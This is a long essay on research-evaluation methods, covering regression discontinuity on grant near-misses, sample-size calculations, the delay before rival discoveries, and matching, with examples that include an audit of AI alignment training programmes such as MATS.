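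Whether an interruption changes measured output depends on how long it lasts relative to how long the work takes. Programmers upload code every day, so a four-week ban could plausibly change what they upload. A four-week delay in the post would hardly have changed the number of papers a biochemist published in 1915, because most of that year's papers would already have been under way. Iaria and colleagues studied an interruption that began with the First World War and lasted more than a decade, and the losses took time to show up in publications.

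Some outcomes mislead more easily than others. For rare events such as releases, a small change in number can be a large percentage change. A measure of whether a developer did any work at all misses a drop from ten contributions a day to five. A count of contributions would catch that drop, but it would also rise if the developer split the same work into smaller pieces. Investigators who choose one main outcome before seeing the data at least avoid picking the one that happened to change.

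### The value of an input and the credit for making it

All these studies estimate how much an input helped its users. The credit due to its maker is different, because it also depends on what would have existed without the maker's work. Suppose a research tool adds 20 papers a year to its users' output, and another group would have built an equivalent three years later. The first group's contribution is 20 × 3 = 60 papers. If the other group was only two months behind, the contribution is about three papers. We can estimate the 20 papers a year from an interruption, but not how far behind the other group was.

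Celera's restricted sequences were evidently valuable, since research suffered when scientists could not use them freely. But the public project sequenced the same genes within two years, so Celera's sequences gave its customers access at most two years earlier. If the rivalry also sped up the public project, Celera deserves some credit for that too, but a comparison of genes cannot detect this effect.

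A user's loss from an interruption is close to the maker's contribution if nobody else would have supplied a substitute in the meantime and the interruption removes everything the maker provided. The second condition often fails. Italy's ban left GitHub Copilot running, although OpenAI had helped to build it, so the effect of the ban would understate what programmers gained from OpenAI even if OpenAI had no competitors. American biochemists lost access to new German papers after 1914 but kept the methods they had learned from earlier ones. If alignment researchers lost access to a company's models, the effect on their work would show the value of that access, which is only part of what the company has contributed to the field.

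Dividing the credit among several makers is also difficult. The war cut American biochemists off from all German biochemistry at once. If they had lost only the work of a single Berlin laboratory, they might have found much the same results in papers from Munich and lost almost nothing. Adding up the losses calculated this way for every German laboratory could give a total far below the 33 per cent that American biochemists lost when all the papers stopped together.

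## Near misses in grants and fellowships

Grants and training places are research inputs too, but the winners were usually stronger applicants to begin with, so their later success may not be due to the award. Regression discontinuity reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above a cutoff with near misses, who fell just short of it. If a fund can afford 20 grants, the applicants ranked 20th and 21st are probably about equally promising, but only one gets the money.

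### How the design works

Suppose that a fellowship scores its applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. The outcome is whether an applicant works full-time in the field 18 months later. Applicants with higher scores tend to do better with or without the fellowship, so the investigator has to separate the effect of the score from the effect of getting in. To do this, the investigator chooses a bandwidth, which is the range of scores to include, then fits one line to the rejected applicants in that range and another to the accepted ones. The estimated effect is the jump between the two lines at the cutoff:

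Yᵢ = a + τDᵢ + b(Sᵢ − c) + dDᵢ(Sᵢ − c) + eᵢ, for applicants with |Sᵢ − c| ≤ h

Yᵢ is the outcome for applicant i, Sᵢ the score, c the cutoff and h the bandwidth. Dᵢ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the rest. The slope is b for rejected applicants and b + d for accepted ones, eᵢ is the unexplained part of the outcome, and τ is the jump in the outcome at the cutoff.

Suppose the line for rejected applicants rises by one percentage point per mark and reaches 42 per cent at the cutoff, while the line for accepted applicants starts there at 54 per cent and rises at the same rate. The jump at the cutoff is then 12 percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, comparing the two groups' averages gives a larger gap, because accepted applicants also have higher scores.

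| Scores included | Near misses in the field | Accepted applicants in the field | Simple gap | Jump at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 37% | 59% | 22 points | 12 points |
| 65 to 75 | 39.5% | 56.5% | 17 points | 12 points |
| 69 to 71 | 41.5% | 54.5% | 13 points | 12 points |

A narrow bandwidth brings the simple gap close to the jump, but it leaves few people to compare.

The design fails if somebody can move chosen applicants across the cutoff. A reviewer who knows the cutoff is 70 might raise a favourite's score from 69, and the applicants just above the cutoff would then differ from those just below in more than funding. Investigators check for this by counting applicants at each score, since a dip at 69 and a pile at 70 would suggest manipulation. They also check whether traits fixed before the decision, such as earlier publications, jump at the cutoff. This second check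 matters more when a committee ranks its applicants and takes the top 20, because every rank has exactly one person and counting can't reveal manipulation.

Some accepted applicants decline their places, and some rejected ones get in later. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of taking part by 60 percentage points and the outcome by 12, the effect on people whose participation depended on the cutoff is 12/0.6 = 20 points. Waldinger used the same division for the Nazi dismissals.

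The estimate applies only to applicants near the funding line. Nobody with a score of 95 was rejected, so the data contain no comparison for the strongest candidates. A funder deciding whether to pay for a few more places needs the effect near the line, but one deciding whether to close the programme also needs to know the effect on the strongest candidates.

### What grants did for applicants near the line

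*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied applications for the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, a rise of 7 per cent. These figures imply that the researchers would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

Jacob and Lefgren think competition among funders may explain the small effect, because good researchers rejected by one funder can get money from another. Suppose that every $1 million produces two papers, that winners have $1.7 million to spend and that near misses raise $1.2 million elsewhere. Winners then have only $0.5 million more and write one extra paper, although $1.7 million pays for 3.4. This difference of one paper understates what the grant achieves, because if the NIH funds the applicant, the other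 funders can spend their $1.2 million on somebody else, whose papers do not appear in the comparison.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant received on average $0.29 million less from the NIH than narrow winners over the next five years, with no detectable difference in the five years after that. Rejection in one round therefore cost them much less than the value of a full grant. They seem to have made up much of the difference with other NIH grants, not with money from the US National Science Foundation, which also gave more to narrow winners.

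Near misses in the Netherlands fell further behind the winners. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a €250,000 grant for recent PhD graduates. The Dutch research council awarded the grant strictly by score, and Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above |
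|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Excluding the first grant, narrow winners had received about €40,000 more than near misses after four years and €180,000 more after eight. Part of the gap arose because some near misses stopped applying. Near misses who did apply for the mid-career grant also won it less often than narrow winners who applied, at 25 per cent (10/40) compared with 44 per cent (26/59). Applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such differences, which makes it unlikely that the narrow winners were simply better.

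Yet applicants just above and just below the funding line had similar publications, citations and h-indices (a combined measure of the two), both before the grant and after it. The grant changed people's careers without measurably changing their research. Later committees may have treated it as a mark of quality, or it may have given its holders time to write better proposals. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where winners later raised more research income but did not differ overall in other academic outputs, although women who won did gain in citations.

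The size of the Dutch effect may be unusual. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison with 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so they had to estimate where the line fell. Near the line, 20 per cent of funded applicants later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18 per cent of unfunded ones. They calculated about a 9 per cent chance that the true difference was zero or negative. They concluded, partly from a statistical model of all 109,624 applications, that early funding does lead to later funding. They attributed this mainly to funded people applying again.

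Their study also casts doubt on evidence that rejection strengthens researchers. Wang and colleagues had reported that near misses who persisted went on to do more highly cited work than narrow winners. Traag and colleagues found the same pattern among people who reapplied, but no difference when they included everyone who had first applied, probably because rejected applicants with weak records give up. Suppose that half the applicants on each side of the line average ten citations per paper and half average five. If all the winners reapply but only the stronger near misses do, the winners who reapply average 7.5 citations and the near misses who reapply average ten, although rejection improved nobody's work. A study of alignment researchers would have the same bias if it followed only the near misses who were still in the field.

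### What alignment training programmes have published

Many people enter alignment research through training programmes, most of which last less than six months. Funders have given them at least $70 million. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two published the response rate of the survey behind their results, and one published its full cost per outcome.

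According to the audit, all 17 score their applicants and reject a large majority, so they already have most of the records a near-miss study needs. Unpublished evaluations may also exist. A representative of MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, said that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated the program in detail several times but had not released the results.

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes. In its alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Only 46 per cent of alumni responded. If that rate applies to the publication question, the share of all alumni who would give the same answer could be anywhere from 36 per cent (0.46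 × 78) to 90 per cent, depending on how the others would have answered. The larger problem, which would remain even if everyone responded, is that alumni have to guess what they would have done without MATS. Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

The MATS representative replied that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to produce hires that would never otherwise have happened. He thinks most of the benefit comes from reducing existential risk, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that substitute measures could be badly misleading. For example, people in the field disagree about whether training models on human ratings has made AI safer or more dangerous. He also objected to randomising admissions, because mentors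 volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and because he thinks AI may match general human abilities within a few years, which would make a weaker cohort a significant loss.

The objection about existential risk is correct, but it applies equally to the placement rates and surveys that programmes already publish. A near-miss study would at least make those figures easier to interpret. It can also use past decisions, so admissions would not have to change. The auditor pointed out that investigators can measure speed by observing how long each applicant takes to get a first job in the field. They would have to look at more than one date. If 60 per cent of fellows and 30 per cent of near misses are in the field after six months, but 70 per cent of both groups are there after 18, a single count at 18 months would show no benefit.

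Selection by mentors makes the design harder to apply, since there may be no common cutoff. If mentors recorded their rankings, an investigator could treat each mentor's list as a separate competition, as Bol and colleagues did with committees. Scores near the cutoff seem to contain a lot of noise. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, the ratings hardly changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. A difference of a few tenths between two applicants is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

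Near misses can also apply to other programmes, which shrinks the estimate just as other grants do. Suppose that a fellowship raises the chance of working in the field by 12 points and that 40 per cent of its near misses attend an equally useful one. The observed gap is then 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points. Investigators should record where near misses trained, but they should not drop those who found another place, who are probably the stronger or more determined applicants.

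Someone who has worked with ML4Good, another training programme, was also concerned that a study comparing the 15th and 16th candidates would leave out the best participants. ML4Good's organisers expect the top three in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 together. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change their careers least. Both claims are plausible, and a regression discontinuity cannot decide between them because there are no rejected applicants of that standard for comparison.

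Outcomes are fairly easy to collect because job histories and publications are largely public. But using old scores raises a privacy question because applicants supplied their details for a selection decision. The auditor recommends either getting new consent or documenting a legal basis for the new use, and not reporting individual results.

### How many applicants a study would need

The main practical obstacle is the number of applicants. Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size is real, and investigators usually aim for 80 per cent. For a simple comparison of two proportions with n people in each group, the smallest gap that reaches this standard is roughly

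gap = 2.8 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. With 100 accepted applicants, 100 near misses and outcomes of about 40 and 60 per cent, the gap is 2.8 × √0.0048 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points. With 30 in each group it is about 35 points. A programme that raised the share of people in the field from 45 to 55 per cent would be doing well, and either study would probably miss it.

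A true regression discontinuity design needs more people than a randomised trial, because accepted applicants have higher scores by definition and the regression has to separate the effect of acceptance from that of the score. The sample must be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between acceptance and score. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (NCEE, 2008), a technical report for the US Department of Education, gives a factor of 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff and 4 when they are evenly spread. The journal version (Schochet, 2009) puts the usual range at three to four.

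A factor of 4 is reasonable for people close to the cutoff, because scores within a narrow band are roughly evenly spread. If a study needs four times the sample but has the same number of people, the smallest gap it can detect doubles.

| Applicants on each side of the line | Simple comparison | Discontinuity regression |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 points | About 70 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 39 points |
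| 400 | 10 points | 19 points |

The factor is larger when investigators start from everyone who applied, because they discard people far from the cutoff. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, used data from four education studies and found that a discontinuity design needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial. Imperfect take-up increases the required sample further. In David McKenzie's example in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a trial needs 264 participants, while a discontinuity design needs 6,568 if the factor is 9 and crossing the cutoff raises participation by only 60 percentage points.

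For bell-curve scores, NCEE gives a factor of only 1.52 when a tenth of applicants get in, but this is relative to a trial that also admits only a tenth. Such a trial needs about 2.8 times as many people as one split evenly, so a near-miss study needs about 4.2 times as many as the evenly split trial.

A single programme is far too small for this. ARENA, which teaches technical skills for alignment research, takes about 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16. Detecting a rise from 45 to 55 per cent would take about 390 people on each side of the line in a simple comparison, or 1,550 in a discontinuity regression. That is 13 or 52 cohorts of 30, respectively, even if every participant had scored close to the line. Programmes would therefore have to pool several years of records with one another, agree on a common outcome and accept an estimate of their average effect. Once they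 have the scores, they can calculate the sample size more exactly with the software package described in *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026).

Until then, a simple comparison of the closest candidates is probably more useful than a regression on a small sample. It is more precise, although it includes some of the advantage that accepted applicants already had. Louie, Rhoads and Mark (2016), in *Challenges to using the regression discontinuity design in educational evaluations*, warn that discontinuity studies with too few people may not produce useful results. They recommend including a randomised trial within the design where possible, which for a fellowship could mean drawing lots among applicants near the line. In a simple comparison, the margin of error matters more than whether the result is significant. If 55 of 100 fellows and 45 of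 100 near misses are in the field, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −4 to +24 points. The programme could be useless or excellent, so this result is not evidence that it failed.

### Whether somebody else would have filled the job

Even a precise estimate of how many fellows got jobs because of a programme would not show how much the field grew. The audit separates whether a fellow would have got the job without the programme from whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. If 12 fellows get jobs they would otherwise have missed, but equally good people would have filled nine of those jobs, the field gains three researchers.

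A near-miss study can also exaggerate the gain when fellows and near misses compete for the same jobs. Suppose there are 100 jobs and, without the programme, each group would get 50. If the programme helps fellows get 56, leaving 44 for the near misses, the gap is 12 jobs but the number of researchers has not changed. If employers could hire everyone suitable, fellows might get 62 jobs and near misses 50, which is the same gap but with 12 more researchers. The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians posed the same problem.

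Published evidence on the second question is scarce. The audit found only one organisation that came close to addressing it, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer had not otherwise been considering. The audit also cites a review of the field's hiring needs, which estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 and suggests that the main shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, employers can probably replace a junior researcher more easily than a senior one, and a high placement rate for juniors is weak evidence of growth.

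Employers could provide better evidence. When an employer hires a fellow, an investigator could ask who else was on the final list and what the employer would have done if the fellow had not applied. Long vacancies and repeated advertisements would also suggest that suitable people are hard to find. Even if every post had another good candidate, a programme that has already tested its fellows would still save employers some of the work of choosing.

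The number of jobs is not fixed either, since some fellows start organisations. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, said the organisation would not exist without MATS. A near-miss study would count him as one placement and leave out the jobs he created. If his organisation hired an applicant MATS had narrowly rejected, that would make MATS look less effective.

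## Rival discoverers and the length of the delay

If one team misses a finding, another may make it later. To judge how much the first team mattered, we need to know how much later the finding would have come without it. Economists have tried to estimate this delay by studying rival teams working on the same problem at about the same time.

### A model of the delay

Suppose that, without the first team, rivals would find a result at a constant rate of r a year. Over a short period of h years, the chance that nobody finds it is about 1 − rh. T years contain T/h such periods, so the chance that nobody finds it in any of them is (1 − rh) multiplied by itself T/h times. As h shrinks, this approaches

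P(nobody finds it within T years) = exp(−rT)

and the expected delay is 1/r years.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected delay | 2 years | 20 years |
| Median delay | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| Chance that nobody has found it after 5 years | 8% | 78% |
| Expected time gained within the first 5 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |

The last row, (1 − exp(−rT))/r, is useful for judging a contribution over a fixed period. If a tool adds 20 papers a year, as in the earlier example, its maker's expected contribution over five years is about 37 papers in the first case and 88 in the second.

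The rate can change over time. In a young, fast-growing field, a rate of 0.05 might double every year. The rates over five years would add up to 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.55, and the chance that nobody finds the result in that time would be exp(−1.55), or 21 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if the rate stayed at 0.05.

Rates also differ between results, so a delay calculated from the average rate is too short. If half of all results have a rate of 0.5 and half have 0.05, the expected delays are two and 20 years, which average 11 years. The average rate is 0.275, which would give a delay of 3.6 years.

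### Races to publish a protein

Some of the best data on rivals come from structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find teams that had independently solved the same or a very similar protein. They counted a race when the second team had deposited its structure before the first team's became public, and so had finished its work without seeing the first team's.

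In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012 and a team at the University of California, Irvine, collected its own in September. Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and its structure became public on 19 June. Leiden's followed on 21 August. Without the Irvine team, the structure would probably have appeared two months later.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. Losers' structures became public about four months after the winners' on average. The penalty for losing was smaller than scientists expect. Of the winning teams, 88 per cent published, and losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Losers also received 21 per cent fewer citations, mostly because they published in less prestigious journals. Winners came slightly more often from top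 universities, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimates.

A citation count is a poor measure of how long a discovery would have been delayed. The winner received about 56 per cent of the pair's citations and the loser 44 per cent, although the structure would have been found only a few months later without the winner. Reputation also affected the split. Well-known laboratories that beat lesser-known ones received 65 per cent of the citations, while lesser-known laboratories that beat well-known ones received 46 per cent.

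Other teams learned that they had lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. These teams outnumbered those that learned after depositing by 1,778 to 979 in the records that include collection dates, so the 5 per cent figure leaves out a great deal of parallel work. Their structures came out 2.1 years after the winner's, but this overstates the delay that would have occurred without the winner, because once they knew they had lost, they took longer, added more structures and wrote more about what the protein does.

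A rough correction uses the pace of the teams that had already deposited, which took about 2.1 years from collecting data to release. The other teams were on average 1.6 years into their projects when they lost, so at the same pace they would have finished about half a year later. They may have been slower to begin with, in which case half a year is too short.

The threat of rivals can speed up research. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped* reports that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins. If the first team had never existed, the second might have felt less pressure and taken longer.

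### From a few months to twenty years

Clancy's review of this research, *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates that a typical academic project has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of losing to a rival. If the project takes a year and the risk stays the same after the team abandons it, the chance that nobody publishes the result within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. If it takes two years, the chance is 74 to 82 per cent.

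These figures depend heavily on the period during which a rival could have won. In Hill and Stein's data, 1,668 of 67,297 projects lost a race, or 2.5 per cent, but they could lose only between deposit and release, which is usually two to six months. If p is the chance of losing during a period of w years, the yearly rate is

r = −ln(1 − p)/w

With a period of four months, r is about 0.075, and the chance that nobody finds the structure within 20 years falls to 22 per cent. That chance is 5 per cent with a period of two months and 37 per cent with six months. The 67,297 projects also include follow-up work on proteins whose structures somebody had already published, which could not lose a race to be first, and Hill and Stein left out races that ended less than two weeks apart. Both choices make the rate look lower than it was for new proteins.

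Assuming that a rate measured over a few months will hold for 20 years is still risky. A new technique may let several teams solve the same protein at about the same time, after which few other teams would still be working on it.

### What counts as the same discovery

Clancy compares several other estimates. Hagstrom surveyed scientists in 1966 about whether others had published their results first. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds studied disputes over who invented something first.

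| Study | What counts as independent discovery | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Somebody else published the scientist's result first | 63% of scientists at least once; about 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | A second team finished before the first team's structure became public | 5% of projects |
| Painter and colleagues | More than one paper introduced the same lasting new term in the same year | 5.6% of such terms |
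| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | The US patent office ruled on a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% of patents |

Hagstrom's two figures are closer than they look. A scientist with a 2.5 per cent chance of losing each project to a rival has a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one after about 40 projects. The patent figure is so low partly because it includes only instances where two people file for substantially the same invention and the patent office opens a case.

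Famous examples give a very different impression. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). Merton had a list of 264 multiple discoveries, but historians' lists don't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer. They also over-represent famous discoveries, which probably attracted more rivals.

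Long lists of multiples could arise even if luck decided who found what. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 368 apples would have no hand on them, 368 would have one and 264 would have two or more. (Bikard's summary, in the thesis discussed below, gives proportions for the last two groups that don't follow from Price's model.)

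The results of newer, automated methods still depend on what counts as a multiple discovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, define multiple discoveries as papers that independently displace the same earlier reference. This definition is broader than one that requires finding the same protein structure, since two papers with different findings can displace the same predecessor. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 papers checked by hand counted as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of those are evidence that a rival existed, because the other 30 came from authors who had spread their own findings over several papers.

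More promising questions attract more teams. Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts this, and the protein data support it. Papers on proteins with racing teams received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy suggests that somebody else might have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering an important idea, which would leave only a 12 per cent chance that nobody found it within 20 years. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but did not look promising beforehand, because few people would have been trying to make them.

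### Rivals who disappear from view

Once a team publishes, its rivals may abandon their projects, and other researchers may never start. The record then ends before we can see when they would have made the same discovery, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose rivals were close behind on six of ten published results, and four of the six gave up when they saw the first paper. Only two duplicate papers appear, so the observed rate of duplication is 20 per cent, even though six of the ten results would have come only a little later without the first team.

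The Protein Data Bank partly solves this problem because it keeps finished structures that never became papers, but it omits rivals who gave up before depositing anything. Most fields have no comparable archive, so a list of published duplicates leaves out both the rivals who finished without publishing and those who gave up, and understates what rivals would have discovered without the first team.

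Patents offer some evidence on how much early disclosure deters rivals. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but later began publishing them 18 months after filing. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues found earlier disclosure reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. This measures the effect of learning about a rival sooner, which is probably smaller than the effect of learning about one at all.

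We can learn more about long delays from wars and closed borders, because they stop rivals from seeing each other's work. Before 1914, the titles of American papers were about as similar to the closest German and Austrian titles as to the closest American ones. Iaria and colleagues found that the similarity to enemy titles declined year by year during the First World War. The two communities' research seems to have diverged instead of producing the same discoveries in parallel, though some scientists may have turned to different wartime problems. The different strengths of Soviet and American mathematics also suggest that some discoveries can go a long time without a second discoverer.

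### Twin discoveries with different consequences

Researchers can also use simultaneous discoveries to study the effects of setting. If two teams make the same discovery in different settings, any difference in what follows probably comes from the settings rather than the discovery. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, compares this to using human twins to separate the effects of genes and environment.

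Bikard found the pairs through citations, because scientists tend to cite both papers in the same parenthesis when two teams share the credit for a finding. He began with the references in about 42,000 articles from 15 leading journals. He kept pairs of papers that had no author in common, appeared no more than one calendar year apart and were usually cited by the same articles. He then checked the text of those articles and accepted only pairs that they always cited side by side.

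This left 720 pairs, covering 578 discoveries. The papers in each pair came out 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 pairs appeared in the same issue of a journal. Bikard asked ten of the discoverers, chosen at random, to describe their work. Nine mentioned the other paper unprompted, and the tenth claimed that the other team had stolen the idea. A later version of the data has 10,927 pairs. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* explains that users can set their own threshold for how similar two papers must be.

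These data cannot show how common independent discovery is, because the method detects a shared discovery only when both papers have enough citations, and so misses rivals whose work nobody noticed. They can still show what happens after a discovery. In 39 cases where a company and a university made the same discovery, the company's team produced more than three times as many inventions from it as the university's. Other inventors were 10 to 20 per cent more likely to cite the company's paper.

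A result could therefore have appeared on time without the first team and still have led to less later work. The university's paper might have appeared within two months, but inventors might have taken years to use it, or never used it. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, used simultaneous discoveries to show that companies tend to overlook academic work done far from their industry's research centres.

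Some twins are also less alike than their citations suggest. Bikard found that some teams had used different animals or instruments, or had taken the discovery further than their rivals. These differences could explain part of what followed. They also matter for the counterfactual, because a rival's version may lack the part that later researchers needed.

### Bounding the delay for one alignment result

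Alignment research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, but many researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of computing researchers, suggests that races can be close. One interviewee recalled two very similar preprints posted two days apart, and another said that fear of losing novelty had led to early posting. Preprints therefore date a result more accurately than journal articles do. Rivals also learn of the result sooner, so more of them may give up before leaving any public trace.

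Suppose a group posts a preprint describing a test for whether a language model is hiding what it knows. An investigator should first define the result by what it lets other people do, such as detecting concealment in models of a certain size with a certain accuracy. "Work on deception" would be too broad, because almost any paper on the subject would count as a duplicate. The investigator should then list preprints, company reports, theses and rejected submissions from the year before and the two years after. People who do not know which paper came first should judge whether each one achieves the same thing.

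The investigator then has to date the start of each project. The first code, experiment logs, grant proposals and workshop abstracts can help. Interviews are essential for finding abandoned projects, although people may exaggerate how close they came to the result. Suppose comparable projects take about a year from first code to preprint.

| Rival project | What it implies about the delay |
|---|---|
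| Finished an equivalent draft by March and posted it in May | At most about two months |
| Began the previous October, then read the March preprint and posted the following January | About seven months at the usual pace |
| Began the previous December and stopped in March | About nine months at the usual pace, if it had succeeded |
| Began after March | Unclear, because the first preprint may have prompted it |

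Only the first row gives a firm upper bound, and it assumes that the draft was equivalent and that its authors would have posted it anyway. The second team may have borrowed from the March preprint or spent extra months making its paper different, so January is not a reliable guide to when it would have finished without the preprint. Unfinished projects can also fail. If the second and third projects each had a 60 per cent chance of success, and their chances were independent, there would be a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent chance that neither produced the result, in which case the delay would depend on people who had not yet started.

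Finding no rivals is weaker evidence of a long delay than it seems. If the investigator chose the result because the group was first, nobody could have published it earlier. To estimate the rate at which rivals succeed, the investigator needs a list of every comparable project the group began, including those where somebody else published first. One two-year project without a successful rival is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 a year, and so with an expected delay of only eight months. At that rate, the probability of no rival succeeding in two years is exp(−2 × 1.5), or about 5 per cent. Thirty such projects without a successful rival would rule out rates above about 0.05 a year at the same standard, if the rate was the same for all of them, which would imply an expected delay of at least 20 years.

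The rivals may have learned the subject from the first group's earlier papers. If the team that finished in March did, the two-month bound applies only to the loss of this one preprint. Had the first group never existed, its closest rival might not have been working on the problem.

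## Building the comparison and checking the estimate

Dated drafts and interviews can show how far behind a rival was on a single result. To estimate how an event affected a whole topic or group of scientists, an investigator needs comparison units. The choice of units can change the estimate, as it did across successive drafts of *Superstar Extinction*.

### Choosing the units and their matches

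Before looking at outcomes, the investigator should write down what counts as a unit, which events qualify, when each one happened, and which outcome and years the study will use. Someone who sets a topic's boundary after seeing the yearly paper counts may unintentionally choose the one that makes a decline look steepest.

Matching means choosing comparison units that resembled each treated unit before the event. Investigators can require a comparison unit to fall within the same band as the treated unit on every trait, as Azoulay and colleagues did for subfields in 2019. Investigators can also combine the traits into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a unit with those traits is treated.

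Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) took the second approach in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* They studied 8,120 social and behavioural scientists who seemed to have started using AI writing tools after ChatGPT's release. The propensity score used each scientist's papers in 2021 and 2022, the standing of the journals, career age, gender, field and whether the scientist's country was English-speaking. They paired each user with the three non-users whose scores were closest. Without matching, the output of users and non-users followed different trends even before ChatGPT's release. After matching, users published considerably more than non-users.

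Filimonovic and colleagues matched scientists only on traits from before the event, but identified AI users partly from papers published after it. They counted scientists as users if words typical of AI-written text took up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–24 than in 2021–22. Scientists who publish more have more chances to use such a word. Suppose each abstract has a 10 per cent chance of containing one, with or without AI. A scientist who had never used one before would have a 19 per cent chance of being counted as a user after two later papers, and a 47 per cent chance after six. People whose output rose for other reasons would therefore be more likely to count as users, and AI would seem to have raised their output even after matching on earlier traits.

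Matching on the outcome itself can also produce a false effect. Suppose treated topics usually publish 40 papers a year and comparison topics 20, and the investigator matches topics that published 30 in the year before the event. The treated topics in those pairs were below their usual output that year, and the comparison topics were above theirs. If both return to their usual output, the treated topics will seem to have gained 20 papers a year from an event that had no effect. Matching on several years of output, or on other traits, reduces the problem.

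### Counts with many zeros

Most small topics have no new papers in some years. In the 2019 study of star deaths, the count of new NIH grants was zero in 57 per cent of the yearly observations, an even larger share than for papers. Some researchers add one to every count so they can take logarithms, but this distorts proportional changes. After the addition, a doubling from 1 paper to 2 becomes a rise from 2 to 3, or 50 per cent, while a doubling from 10 to 20 becomes a rise from 11 to 21, or 91 per cent. If the treated topics are smaller than the comparison topics, and all of them double, the event will seem to have slowed the growth of the treated ones.

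A Poisson model with fixed effects avoids this by modelling the average count directly. Each topic has its own constant, γᵢ, which multiplies its expected count by exp(γᵢ) in every year. The model asks how a topic's total is spread over the years, and the expected share in year t is

exp(xᵢₜβ) / Σₛ exp(xᵢₛβ)

where xᵢₜ contains everything else in the equation, such as the calendar year and whether the event has happened. The constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so nobody has to estimate one for each of 34,218 subfields. A topic with no papers in any year drops out because it has no total to spread.

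With one period before the event and one after, the estimate is a ratio of totals. Suppose three treated topics publish 0, 4 and 6 papers before the event and 1, 2 and 5 after it, while the comparison topics go from 10 papers to 12 in total. The treated total, which includes the topic that started at zero, falls from 10 to 8. The ratio is therefore (8/10)/(12/10) = 0.67, a fall of a third relative to the comparison topics.

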